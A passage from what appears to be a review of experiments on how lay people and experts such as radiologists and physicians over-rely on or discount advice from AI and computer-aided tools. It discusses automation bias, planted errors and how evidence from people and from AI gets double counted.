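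Feedback corrected some of this. Participants who saw the real scores after every set adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Kelly and colleagues had matched the AI's accuracy to the other person's on each topic, but after all 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person. Their feedback was complete and immediate, which is better than most workplaces provide and meets one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning.

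### Projecting human difficulty

A user who knows nothing about how an AI works may judge it by how hard tasks are for people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. In their model, people assume that anyone's chance of success rises with ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. They therefore treat failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability and success on a hard one as strong evidence of high ability. This works reasonably well for judging schoolchildren, but people who apply it to an AI will misjudge it if different tasks are hard for the AI than for people.

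Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school survey, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but its success was unrelated to how hard people found the problem. Another 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 predicted a random person's. For each ten-point rise in difficulty, predictions fell by about 6.5 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants relied less on human difficulty when predicting ChatGPT's performance, but relying on it at all was a mistake in this case because it was unrelated to ChatGPT's success. They also lowered their predictions more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

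Another experiment tested whether experience would correct the mistake. Participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI, half on problems that people find easy and half on problems they find hard. After each choice they learned whether their pick had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants then chose who should do ten more problems of each kind.

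| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People on easy problems, AI on hard ones | 14.4 |
| AI on both | 13.2 |
| People on both | 10.1 |
| AI on easy problems, people on hard ones | 8.9 |

Dreyfuss and Raux gave the AI a name and had it type out its answers like a chatbot for 59 participants. Of these, 55% made the best choice and 34% used the AI for everything. The other 58 saw the AI presented as an impersonal black box, and 73% of them made the best choice while 15% used the AI for everything. The human-like presentation apparently encouraged people to expect the AI to succeed where a human would. Participants who overused the AI lost only about one right answer in 20, so they had little reason to notice the mistake.

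Projection can also lead people to avoid a good tool. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing. The mistakes were all equally useless, but some were more reasonable than others. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is closer to the question than advice on baby food. Belief in Dewey's performance fell 80% more among the 454 parents who saw the less reasonable mistakes than among the 451 who saw the more reasonable ones. Those who saw the less reasonable mistakes were also less likely to choose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles (39% compared with 49%) and to use Dewey afterwards (1.3% compared with 3.3%, a difference of about nine people).

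Both groups of parents judged the same chatbot, Dewey, so their different views of its quality could not both be right. Dreyfuss and Raux report that parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, which suggests that the parents who saw the stranger mistakes were too pessimistic.

### When easy errors did not matter more

Contrary to expectation, a later experiment did not find that people reacted more harshly to an AI's mistakes on easy tasks than on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams, some simple and some complex. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. To measure how willing participants were to rely on the AI, the experiment had them bid for the chance to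 use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

Anthis and colleagues registered their predictions in advance. As they predicted, bids fell as errors increased, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They also predicted that errors on easy diagrams would lower bids more than errors on hard ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, but this gap could easily have been due to chance. Their prediction that the gap would widen with several errors also failed.

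Finally, they predicted that errors on easy diagrams would lower bids at least as much as two extra errors on hard ones, within a margin of five cents. This held when they compared three easy errors with five hard ones, but not when they compared one easy error with three hard ones. The whole drop from one error to five was only about six cents, so with a five-cent margin even the first result is weak evidence.

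The bids also varied surprisingly little with the AI's record. A risk-neutral participant who expected the AI to keep succeeding 90% of the time should have bid 45 cents, and one who expected a 50% success rate should have bid 25 cents. Between those two rates, actual bids fell by six cents instead of 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the AI, so some may have doubted themselves as well as the tool.

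There were still signs of projection. In questionnaires given before and after, easy errors lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than hard ones did. In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues also found that people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. They suggest that people can accept an unusual pattern of errors if it is easy to see. Their participants saw the tasks in order of difficulty and then a summary of the results, whereas participants in the first mathematics experiment saw a single result. Having more results does not always help, since a third of those using the human-like AI in the 60-choice experiment still gave it everything.

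### Trained tutors and lay people

None of these AI experiments recruited people for their professional skill. Vafa and colleagues used Prolific, a site for paid research participants, Kelly and colleagues used Mechanical Turk, and Anthis and colleagues recruited a broad sample of American adults. The parents who judged Dewey had a stake in its advice but were not paediatricians. Applying the results to experts is therefore an inference, and experts could judge AI better or worse than these participants did. They may know more about which tasks are hard for the tool. But if they forget how hard their work is for others, as Hinds's predictors seem to have done, they may see an AI's mistake as more basic than it is and dismiss the tool too soon.

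Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did compare trained people with lay people in *AI Knows Best?*, but they studied reliance on single answers, not how people generalise. They asked 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning specific and tied to the student's effort. Everyone first took a short training module, then judged 20 examples without AI and 20 in each of several conditions that showed GPT-4's verdicts, sometimes with explanations. In each set of 20, the AI was wrong on four.

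The table compares the version without AI and the version with verdicts but no explanations. In the version without AI, "matched" means people gave the same answer as the AI without seeing it. The last row uses d′, a measure of how well people distinguish right advice from wrong, calculated from the group averages.

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Lay people, no AI | Lay people, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
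| Right overall | 70% | 70% | 71% | 74% |
| Matched the AI when it was right | 75% | 79% | 78% | 87% |
| Matched the AI when it was wrong | 52% | 66% | 54% | 76% |
| d′ | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

When shown the AI's verdicts, the tutors accepted fewer wrong ones than the lay people did, but they also rejected more right ones. Their d′ was almost the same as the lay people's, so they were more reluctant to agree with the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. Seeing the verdicts reduced d′ in both groups because it drew people towards the AI's answer even when they would have been right alone. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 80%, more than either group did.

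Chen and colleagues conclude that experienced tutors miss out on some of the benefit of AI by overriding its correct suggestions. The evidence that they benefited less is weak, because a test found no reliable difference in how much AI helped the tutors and the comparison group. The tutors were also much younger, 22 on average compared with 39, and came from a different source.

The tutors were no better than lay people at the task without AI, which is a bigger problem for drawing conclusions about expertise. They had professional training but lacked the proven skill at this task that would make them domain experts. They may have been reluctant because they felt more expert than they were, like the people in He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's experiment who overrated themselves and rejected good advice. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues did not report how expert the tutors felt.

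## Experiments that give experts wrong advice

Medical researchers have tested how proven specialists respond to a tool's mistakes. They show doctors a set of cases with the tool's suggestions, some of which are deliberately wrong, and count how often the doctors still reach the right answer. Skitka used the same method with students in a simulated cockpit.

To measure the harm from wrong advice, researchers need to know how experts do on the same cases with no advice. Suppose doctors score 80% with right suggestions and 50% with wrong ones. Part of that 30-point gap may come from the right suggestions helping them. If the doctors score 70% alone, wrong suggestions lower their score by 20 points, but if they score 55% alone, the drop is only five points.

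In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues added this second comparison only after a surprising result. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The researchers used a real tool's errors, choosing 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had failed to mark correctly. Twenty professional readers using the tool's marks recalled only 52% of the cancers for further tests. The missing marks might have misled them, or the cancers might have been hard to see.

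To find out, Alberdi and colleagues gave the same films without marks to 19 other readers. This group caught significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was largest for those the tool had missed. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, but weaker qualifications are unlikely to explain the lower score of the group that used the tool, because it had 12 radiologists and the other group had only six.

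### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether long experience protects radiologists from wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

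| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

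All three groups gave the suggested category about equally often when it was right, so the very experienced readers did not do better simply by rejecting more advice. The inexperienced readers may not have distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones at all. If all their mistakes on the wrongly labelled mammograms came from copying, they gave the suggested category about 80% of the time whether it was right or wrong. On the same assumption, d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, was about zero for the inexperienced readers, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. The true values could be higher, because BI-RADS has several categories and a reader can choose a wrong one other than the one suggested.

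We would expect this pattern if expertise protects people from wrong advice. But the very experienced group had only five readers. Also, nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so it is unclear how much of the fall in accuracy was due to wrong suggestions misleading readers and how much to the lack of correct ones.

The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists misleading evidence. A tool that is wrong 30% of the time, as this one was on the 40 test mammograms, has only about a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right. A radiologist who recognised that all ten were correct had good reason to trust the tool more than it deserved. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than this simulated one, and that the readings had no consequences. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead very experienced radiologists,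 but not how often this happens in screening.

The same review describes a 2026 eye-tracking study that did have a baseline. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI marks. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so this study is also a poor guide to how often such misses happen in practice.

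### Harm and missing help

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had more training in AI than most doctors (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025; final version in *NEJM AI*, 2026). All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

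Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence cited and the next steps proposed. In the 2025 report, physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed group's advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if those errors did not affect scores on the other half, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points.

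The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it does not measure harm relative to no advice. If these physicians would have scored 73% without advice, the flawed recommendations did no net harm, and the whole difference came from the right advice the other group received. If they would have scored 85%, the whole difference was harm. The trial also didn't include untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course protected anyone.

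Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden. Participants first had 30 seconds per photograph to choose, without advice, between a normal eardrum, an acute infection, and fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. They then saw the photographs again in a new order, with probabilities from an invented AI that favoured the right diagnosis on 18 and a wrong one on three.

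| | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18 photographs with right suggestions | 67% | 83% |
| 3 photographs with wrong suggestions | 41% | 25% |

With the AI, participants did 58 points worse on the three wrongly labelled photographs than on the others. Those three photographs were harder even without the AI, which explains 26 of the points. Another 16 came from right suggestions improving performance, and the remaining 16 from wrong suggestions reducing it. Comparing only right and wrong advice would therefore have overstated the harm more than threefold, as 58 points instead of 16.

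The AI also raised overall accuracy from 64% to 75%, because its right suggestions outnumbered its wrong ones by six to one. For every 100 answers, right suggestions added about 14 correct ones and wrong suggestions removed about two. Participants would have scored 86% if they had copied the AI every time.

Some of the changes were probably not due to the AI. Participants first saw every photograph without suggestions, and on second viewing they abandoned 9% of their right answers even when the AI agreed with them. On the three photographs where the AI was wrong, they abandoned 54%. Their average confidence on those three stayed at 3.2 out of 6 while their accuracy fell.

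### Whether experience protects

Hedman and colleagues concluded that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors, the 34 with at least 11 years of clinical work. They measured automation bias by dividing the number of right answers that people abandoned after wrong advice by the number they kept. This ratio was 1.4 for the students and 0.9 for the most experienced doctors, who therefore kept more right answers than they abandoned.

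But a ratio of 0.9 still means that the most experienced doctors gave up about 47% of their right answers. Their accuracy on the three wrongly labelled photographs fell from 56% to 36%, slightly more than the students' did, from 35% to 17%. They were still more accurate than the students after the wrong advice because their accuracy was higher to begin with.

They did use advice better than the students in two ways. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer about 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the students. They also abandoned their right answers less often after wrong advice (47% compared with 58%). This agrees with what Dratsch and colleagues found in mammography, but this experiment had only three wrong suggestions, so one unusual photograph could change the result.

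A study of autism diagnosis seems to show much stronger protection. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to decide from written records whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Each clinician read four records, two of them with a program that highlights relevant behaviour and suggests a diagnosis. Clinicians counted as experienced if they had only finished medical training. Experienced clinicians were right 67% of the time when the program was wrong, while trainees never were. Trainees did better when the program was right, at 69% compared with 56%.

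Those percentages for wrong suggestions come from only ten decisions. The experienced clinicians got four of six right, and the trainees got none of four. If training made no difference, all four right answers would still come from the experienced clinicians about 7% of the time. The researchers had also left a sentence in one record saying that the child had autism, while the program suggested otherwise. Only two of the six clinicians who read that record with the program reached the right conclusion.

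Leroy and colleagues suggest that experienced clinicians were usefully sceptical of the program but sometimes trusted their own judgement too much. The results fit that explanation, but the clinicians could also have just paid the program little attention. They were right 59% of the time with the program and 68% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) had a much larger sample of 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

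The radiologists rated wrong advice well below right advice, while the other doctors rated the two more similarly. The radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice labelled as coming from AI. But the label had no detectable effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses, and many followed wrong advice that they had given low ratings. A survey of what doctors think of a tool may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it.

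When the advice was wrong, 27.5% of the radiologists got both X-rays wrong and 28.3% got both right. Among the other doctors, 41.7% got both wrong and 17.3% got both right. That works out to an accuracy of about 50% for the radiologists and 38% for the others. With right advice, accuracy was about 40 points higher for the radiologists and 38 points higher for the others. So the radiologists were more accurate with either kind of advice, but the difference between right and wrong advice was just as large for them. Without a group that received no advice, it is impossible to tell whether the radiologists resisted wrong advice or knew more to start with.

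Gaube and colleagues call doctors "susceptible" if they were wrong both times they received wrong advice, but two cases are too few to tell whether a particular doctor is susceptible. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, about a quarter would fail both times and a quarter would succeed both times, which is close to what happened.

### How an aid can help weak readers and harm strong ones

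A tool with no effect on a group's average may still help some people and harm others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues looked for such differences in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (2013), using an earlier trial of the CAD tool that Alberdi and colleagues had used. In that trial, 50 professional readers judged 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, both with and without the tool's marks. The original researchers had found no significant average effect.

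Povyakalo and colleagues scored each reader's skill without the tool as

skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

where sensitivity is the share of cancers the reader recalls for further tests and specificity is the share of healthy cases the reader does not recall. A perfect reader scores 1 and a reader who recalls cases at random scores 0. With the tool, the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six most skilled readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones.

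The tool did poorly on the cancers that people also found hard. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones, or 27%. Without the tool, the six best readers caught 40% of the harder cancers and the other readers caught 29%. A loss of 14.5 percentage points would put the best readers at about 26%, below the 29% that the other readers caught without the tool.

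One possible explanation is that a mark can draw attention to a cancer the reader would have overlooked, while the absence of a mark can lead the reader to dismiss a cancer they would otherwise have recalled. Weak readers gain more from the first effect, and strong readers lose more from the second.

Suppose a tool marks 30 of 100 difficult cancers. Working alone, a strong reader would find 40 of the 100 and a weak reader 20, and the tool is equally likely to mark a cancer whether or not the reader would have found it. With the tool, both readers find half of the marked cancers they would have missed, but miss half of the unmarked cancers they would have found.

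| | Strong reader | Weak reader |
|---|---|---|
| Finds alone | 40 | 20 |
| Would miss, but the tool marks | 18 | 24 |
| Would find, but the tool does not mark | 28 | 14 |
| Gains from marks | 9 | 12 |
| Loses from missing marks | 14 | 7 |
| Finds with the tool | 35 | 25 |

The tool costs the strong reader five cancers and gains the weak reader five, so the average does not change. More generally, let h be the share of cancers a reader finds alone, t the share the tool marks, and k the share of disagreements in which the reader goes along with the tool. The change in the reader's detection rate is

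k(1 − h)t − kh(1 − t) = k(t − h).

The tool therefore moves every reader's performance towards its own, so strong readers can do worse with it even if they are no more gullible than weak ones. They could avoid this only by being better at judging which missing marks to ignore.

The formula does not fully explain the loss that Povyakalo and colleagues found. With the tool at 27% and the best readers at 40%, the readers would lose about 14 points even if they deferred completely (k = 1), slightly less than the observed loss. They may have dismissed unmarked cancers more readily than they accepted new marks, or chance may have exaggerated the loss, which has a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 25.7 points.

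Chance may well have played a part. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoff between the two groups of readers after seeing where the tool seemed to do harm, and only six readers scored above it. People chosen for high scores on one occasion also tend to score lower on another, with or without a tool. The researchers doubt that this explains their result, because readers' skill scores were not significantly related to how many cancers they caught without the tool. They call the analysis exploratory, and confirming the result would require a new trial with the groups defined in advance.

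*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT-o1 helped less experienced doctors without clearly harming more experienced ones. The study recruited 28 doctors at four levels of experience, from those who had just finished residency to consultant haematologists. Each doctor diagnosed five patients alone, again after seeing the ten diagnoses the model ranked as most likely, and a third time after reading its reasoning. The errors in the advice were the model's real mistakes, not ones planted for the experiment. The two less experienced groups improved significantly. The two groups of haematologists did not, partly because they had started with high scores. Once the doctors had seen the model's list, the four groups no longer differed significantly.

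When the list omitted the right diagnosis, the doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and reading the model's reasoning did not help. Yu and colleagues counted unchanged and worse answers together, which makes the result hard to interpret. A doctor who was wrong before and after seeing the list is in the same category as one who gave up a right answer because of it.

### From planted errors to everyday practice

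Researchers plant errors because real ones can be too rare to study. If a tool is wrong on 1% of cases, a radiologist would have to read about 1,200 cases to see the 12 errors that Dratsch and colleagues included in 40. Planting errors also lets researchers change the advice while keeping the case the same. Gaube and colleagues randomly chose which X-rays came with wrong advice for each doctor, so the difficulty of particular X-rays cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

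However, these experiments reveal little about how much harm tools do in use. Wrong suggestions made up 14% of the total in the eardrum study, 25% in the chest X-ray study and 30% of the test cases in the mammography study. Harm across all patients should be smaller where errors are rarer. But each error could be harder to catch, because a doctor who has seen hundreds of correct outputs has less reason to check the next one. The experiments cannot show how large that effect is, because most gave doctors only a short time with the tool.

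Invented errors may also differ from real ones. The CAD tool in Povyakalo and colleagues' analysis mostly missed cancers that people miss too, so readers were less able to correct it. An error that researchers plant on an easy case is easier to notice, but one designed to be plausible may be harder to notice than most of a real tool's mistakes.

Doctors may also take less care when nothing is at stake. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up to the chest X-ray experiment with 106 radiologists and 117 other doctors, lists this among its limits. Participants knew their answers would not affect a patient's treatment, which may have changed how much they relied on the advice. In a hospital, a doctor has more reason to be careful, but may also have less time and more interruptions.

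Finally, a doctor can reject a wrong suggestion without knowing anything about the tool. None of these experiments asked doctors to predict which cases the tool would get wrong before they saw its output. Experienced doctors' protection against wrong advice may therefore come entirely from their skill at the cases. If so, it would disappear on cases they could not solve themselves.

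## Experiments in which experts discount good advice

Experts can lose accuracy by rejecting good advice as well as by following bad advice. To measure the loss from rejecting good advice, researchers have offered experts advice from sources that were often more accurate than the experts, and recorded how much of it they used.

### Security professionals making forecasts

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compared 70 national security professionals, mostly US government employees and contractors, with 301 lay people from Mechanical Turk. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. Everyone then saw the same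 advice and could revise their answers, but Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

They measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Someone who starts at 60%, sees advice of 20% and moves to 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.25. Earlier research suggests that people should usually move about halfway towards a randomly chosen peer's estimate, but that they typically move only about a third of the way.

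The lay people gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to advice labelled as a person's, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups' final forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as a person's, but the lay people's were more accurate when it was labelled as an algorithm's. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring the advice.

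The evidence that ignoring the advice made the professionals less accurate is weaker than the evidence that they ignored it. Logg and colleagues scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible), and an answer of 50% always scores 0.5. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Britain, but 1.55 on sanctions, because it gave sanctions a 12% chance and they were imposed just before the deadline. Its average was 0.68, so copying it on all three questions would have been less accurate than answering 50% each time. With so few questions, a different set could have changed which group did better. The professionals forecast more often at work than the lay people did, but nobody had tested whether they were good at it.

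The professionals' reluctance was not specific to algorithms and may have come from confidence in their own judgement. In another of the experiments, 88% of lay participants chose to stake a bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66% chose the algorithm's over their own.

### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on a task close to their normal work. They read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability that various conditions were present. For some X-rays they saw an AI's probabilities, and for some they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each answer with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

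The AI was more accurate by this standard than 78% of the radiologists, yet access to it did not improve their accuracy on average. They did take its output into account, since their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Before starting, they had read about the AI's performance and seen its output for 50 example patients, and only 16% later described it as inaccurate.

The average combined gains and losses. The radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and worse when it gave a middling probability. More information should not make people less accurate on average if they use it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with the best estimates possible from the same information.

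The comparison relies on odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 80% is odds of 4. The correct method, Bayes' rule, is to start with the odds from one's own reading and multiply them by a likelihood ratio. This is how much more often the AI gives a particular output when the condition is present than when it is absent. Agarwal and colleagues allowed for people who give either source too much or too little weight:

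log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from own reading).

If radiologists used the AI correctly, b and d would both equal 1, with a likelihood ratio that accounts for what the radiologist has already seen. The researchers estimated the weights from data on radiologists who had read the same patients' X-rays both with and without the AI. In the best-fitting version of the model, the radiologists gave their own readings nearly the right weight (d = 0.88) and the AI far too little (b = 0.26).

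In an interview with Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring offered the explanation that radiologists learn how reliable their own readings are over years of judging X-rays, but have no such experience with the AI. In a separate experiment with fact-checkers, the main problem was that people overrated their own information. If Moehring is right, the radiologists had domain expertise and a good sense of its limits but lacked tool knowledge.

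Underweighting the AI's advice cannot explain why the advice sometimes made the radiologists less accurate, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same image.

In an invented example of how this can go wrong, 100 of 1,000 patients have a certain condition. A radiologist looks for a shadow on the X-ray, and an AI analyses the same shadow in more detail.

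| What the radiologist and the AI find | Patients with the condition | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow, and the AI gives 30% | 18 | 42 |
| Shadow, and the AI gives 62% | 62 | 38 |
| No shadow, and the AI gives 2% | 20 | 820 |

Half of the 160 patients with a shadow have the condition, so a radiologist who sees a shadow starts with an estimate of 50%. If the AI then gives 30%, the radiologist should become less worried, because 18 of the 60 patients in that row have the condition, making 30% the correct estimate.

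Only 10% of all the patients have the condition, so an AI output of 30% looks like a warning by itself. The AI gives this output for 18% of patients with the condition and 4.7% of those without it, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent source multiplies odds of 1 by 3.9 and gets a probability of 79%. This counts the shadow twice, once in the radiologist's reading and once in the AI's. Among patients with a shadow, the AI gives 30% for 22.5% of those with the condition and 52.5% of those without it. The correct ratio is 0.43, which lowers the odds from 1 to 0.43.

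| How the radiologist uses the AI's 30% | Final estimate |
|---|---|
| Correctly | 30% |
| Gives it too little weight (b = 0.26) | 45% |
| Treats it as independent | 79% |
| Makes both errors | 59% |

In this case, underweighting the AI limits the error from double counting. Telling the radiologist to trust the AI more, without explaining the overlap, would make the estimate worse.

The real radiologists showed the same pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, their average estimate went up, although correct use of the AI would have lowered it. In about 23% of their readings, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own information would shift the estimate in the opposite direction from the correct calculation, and in those readings the AI made them less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most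 cases are best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output.

### Changing only the label

The radiologists may have discounted the AI because it was an AI, or because they would discount any unfamiliar source. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) tested the effect of the AI label with 372 Danish primary care doctors. The doctors read descriptions of patients with a possible urinary tract infection and gave their judgement before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. Some saw an AI prediction, and others saw the result of a dipstick, a common urine test. The two signals were equally accurate.

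The doctors changed their beliefs 41% less when the signal came from the AI. About a third of them largely ignored the AI's signal. The doctors in this group worked at clinics that used less technology, but they otherwise practiced and prescribed much like their colleagues.

This is stronger evidence of distrust of AI than the forecasting experiment, because the security professionals in that experiment discounted human advice too. But the doctors already knew the comparison test well, and they might have responded just as weakly to a new laboratory test with an unfamiliar name. The 41% also doesn't show how far they were from the best use of the AI, since they could have been giving the dipstick too much weight.

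The doctors who did use the AI made a mistake similar to the radiologists' by treating its prediction and another signal as separate evidence, even though the other signal added nothing to the prediction. They also overlooked that positive and negative results were not equally informative. According to Huang and colleagues, such errors led the doctors to prescribe more antibiotics with the AI signal, even though they trusted it less.

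### Chatbots that scored higher than their users

In a late 2023 experiment, a chatbot outscored the doctors who had access to it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. Graders scored the diagnoses, the reasons for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each doctor was in.

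The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave the cases directly to GPT-4, its median score was 92%.

The doctors may never have seen the excellent advice, so they did not necessarily reject it. They had to write their own questions to the chatbot, whereas the researchers had refined their instructions over several attempts. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the questions may explain the gap. Nearly three in five of the doctors had used such a chatbot less than once a month or never.

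*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), which reports a later trial with the same cases and scoring method, supports this explanation. Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on the differences. Doctors averaged 85% if they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% if they gave their own answers first, compared with 75% using only conventional sources. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly higher than the average for doctors who saw its analysis first. GPT-4 was no more accurate in this trial than in the earlier one, so the improvement probably came from how the doctors worked with it.

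But the AI's second opinions were not fully independent. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's own list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with only 3% when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues think the doctors' answers influenced the AI. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as separate confirmation would then be double counting, as the radiologists did.

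A trial in which everyone in the AI group saw the AI's suggestions gives clearer evidence that doctors reject good advice. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, on difficult cases of kidney disease. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 37% of the time, compared with 57% for doctors who saw suggestions from GPT-5, a newer model, and 77% for GPT-5 alone.

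The doctors in the AI group answered each case before seeing GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 cases they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, but they corrected only 85 of those answers (48%). Bentegeac and colleagues call this a failure of uptake. The AI still helped a great deal, with no clear difference in benefit by specialty or experience, though the trial was too small to rule one out.

Only one of the doctors' 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. The 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so the doctors' error rate when it was wrong could have been higher than 1 in 69.

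### Experience, skill and knowing one's own ability

In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI, according to Agarwal and colleagues. In 2024, some of the same researchers used data from 140 of the radiologists to look for predictors of who gained. Years of experience did not predict this, although they should help to if long experience makes experts better or worse at using advice. Specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools before did not predict it either, and accuracy without the AI was not a reliable predictor.

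The last result depends on measuring skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, as the 2024 analysis did, because unusually low scores tend to rise on a second test anyway. When the researchers used the same patients for both, weaker radiologists falsely appeared to gain much more.

Knowing one's own accuracy may matter more than experience. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 online participants to judge whether people in 160 photographs were over 21. Some had AI help on half of the photographs. Participants knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. The researchers measured each person's calibration on the photographs they judged alone.

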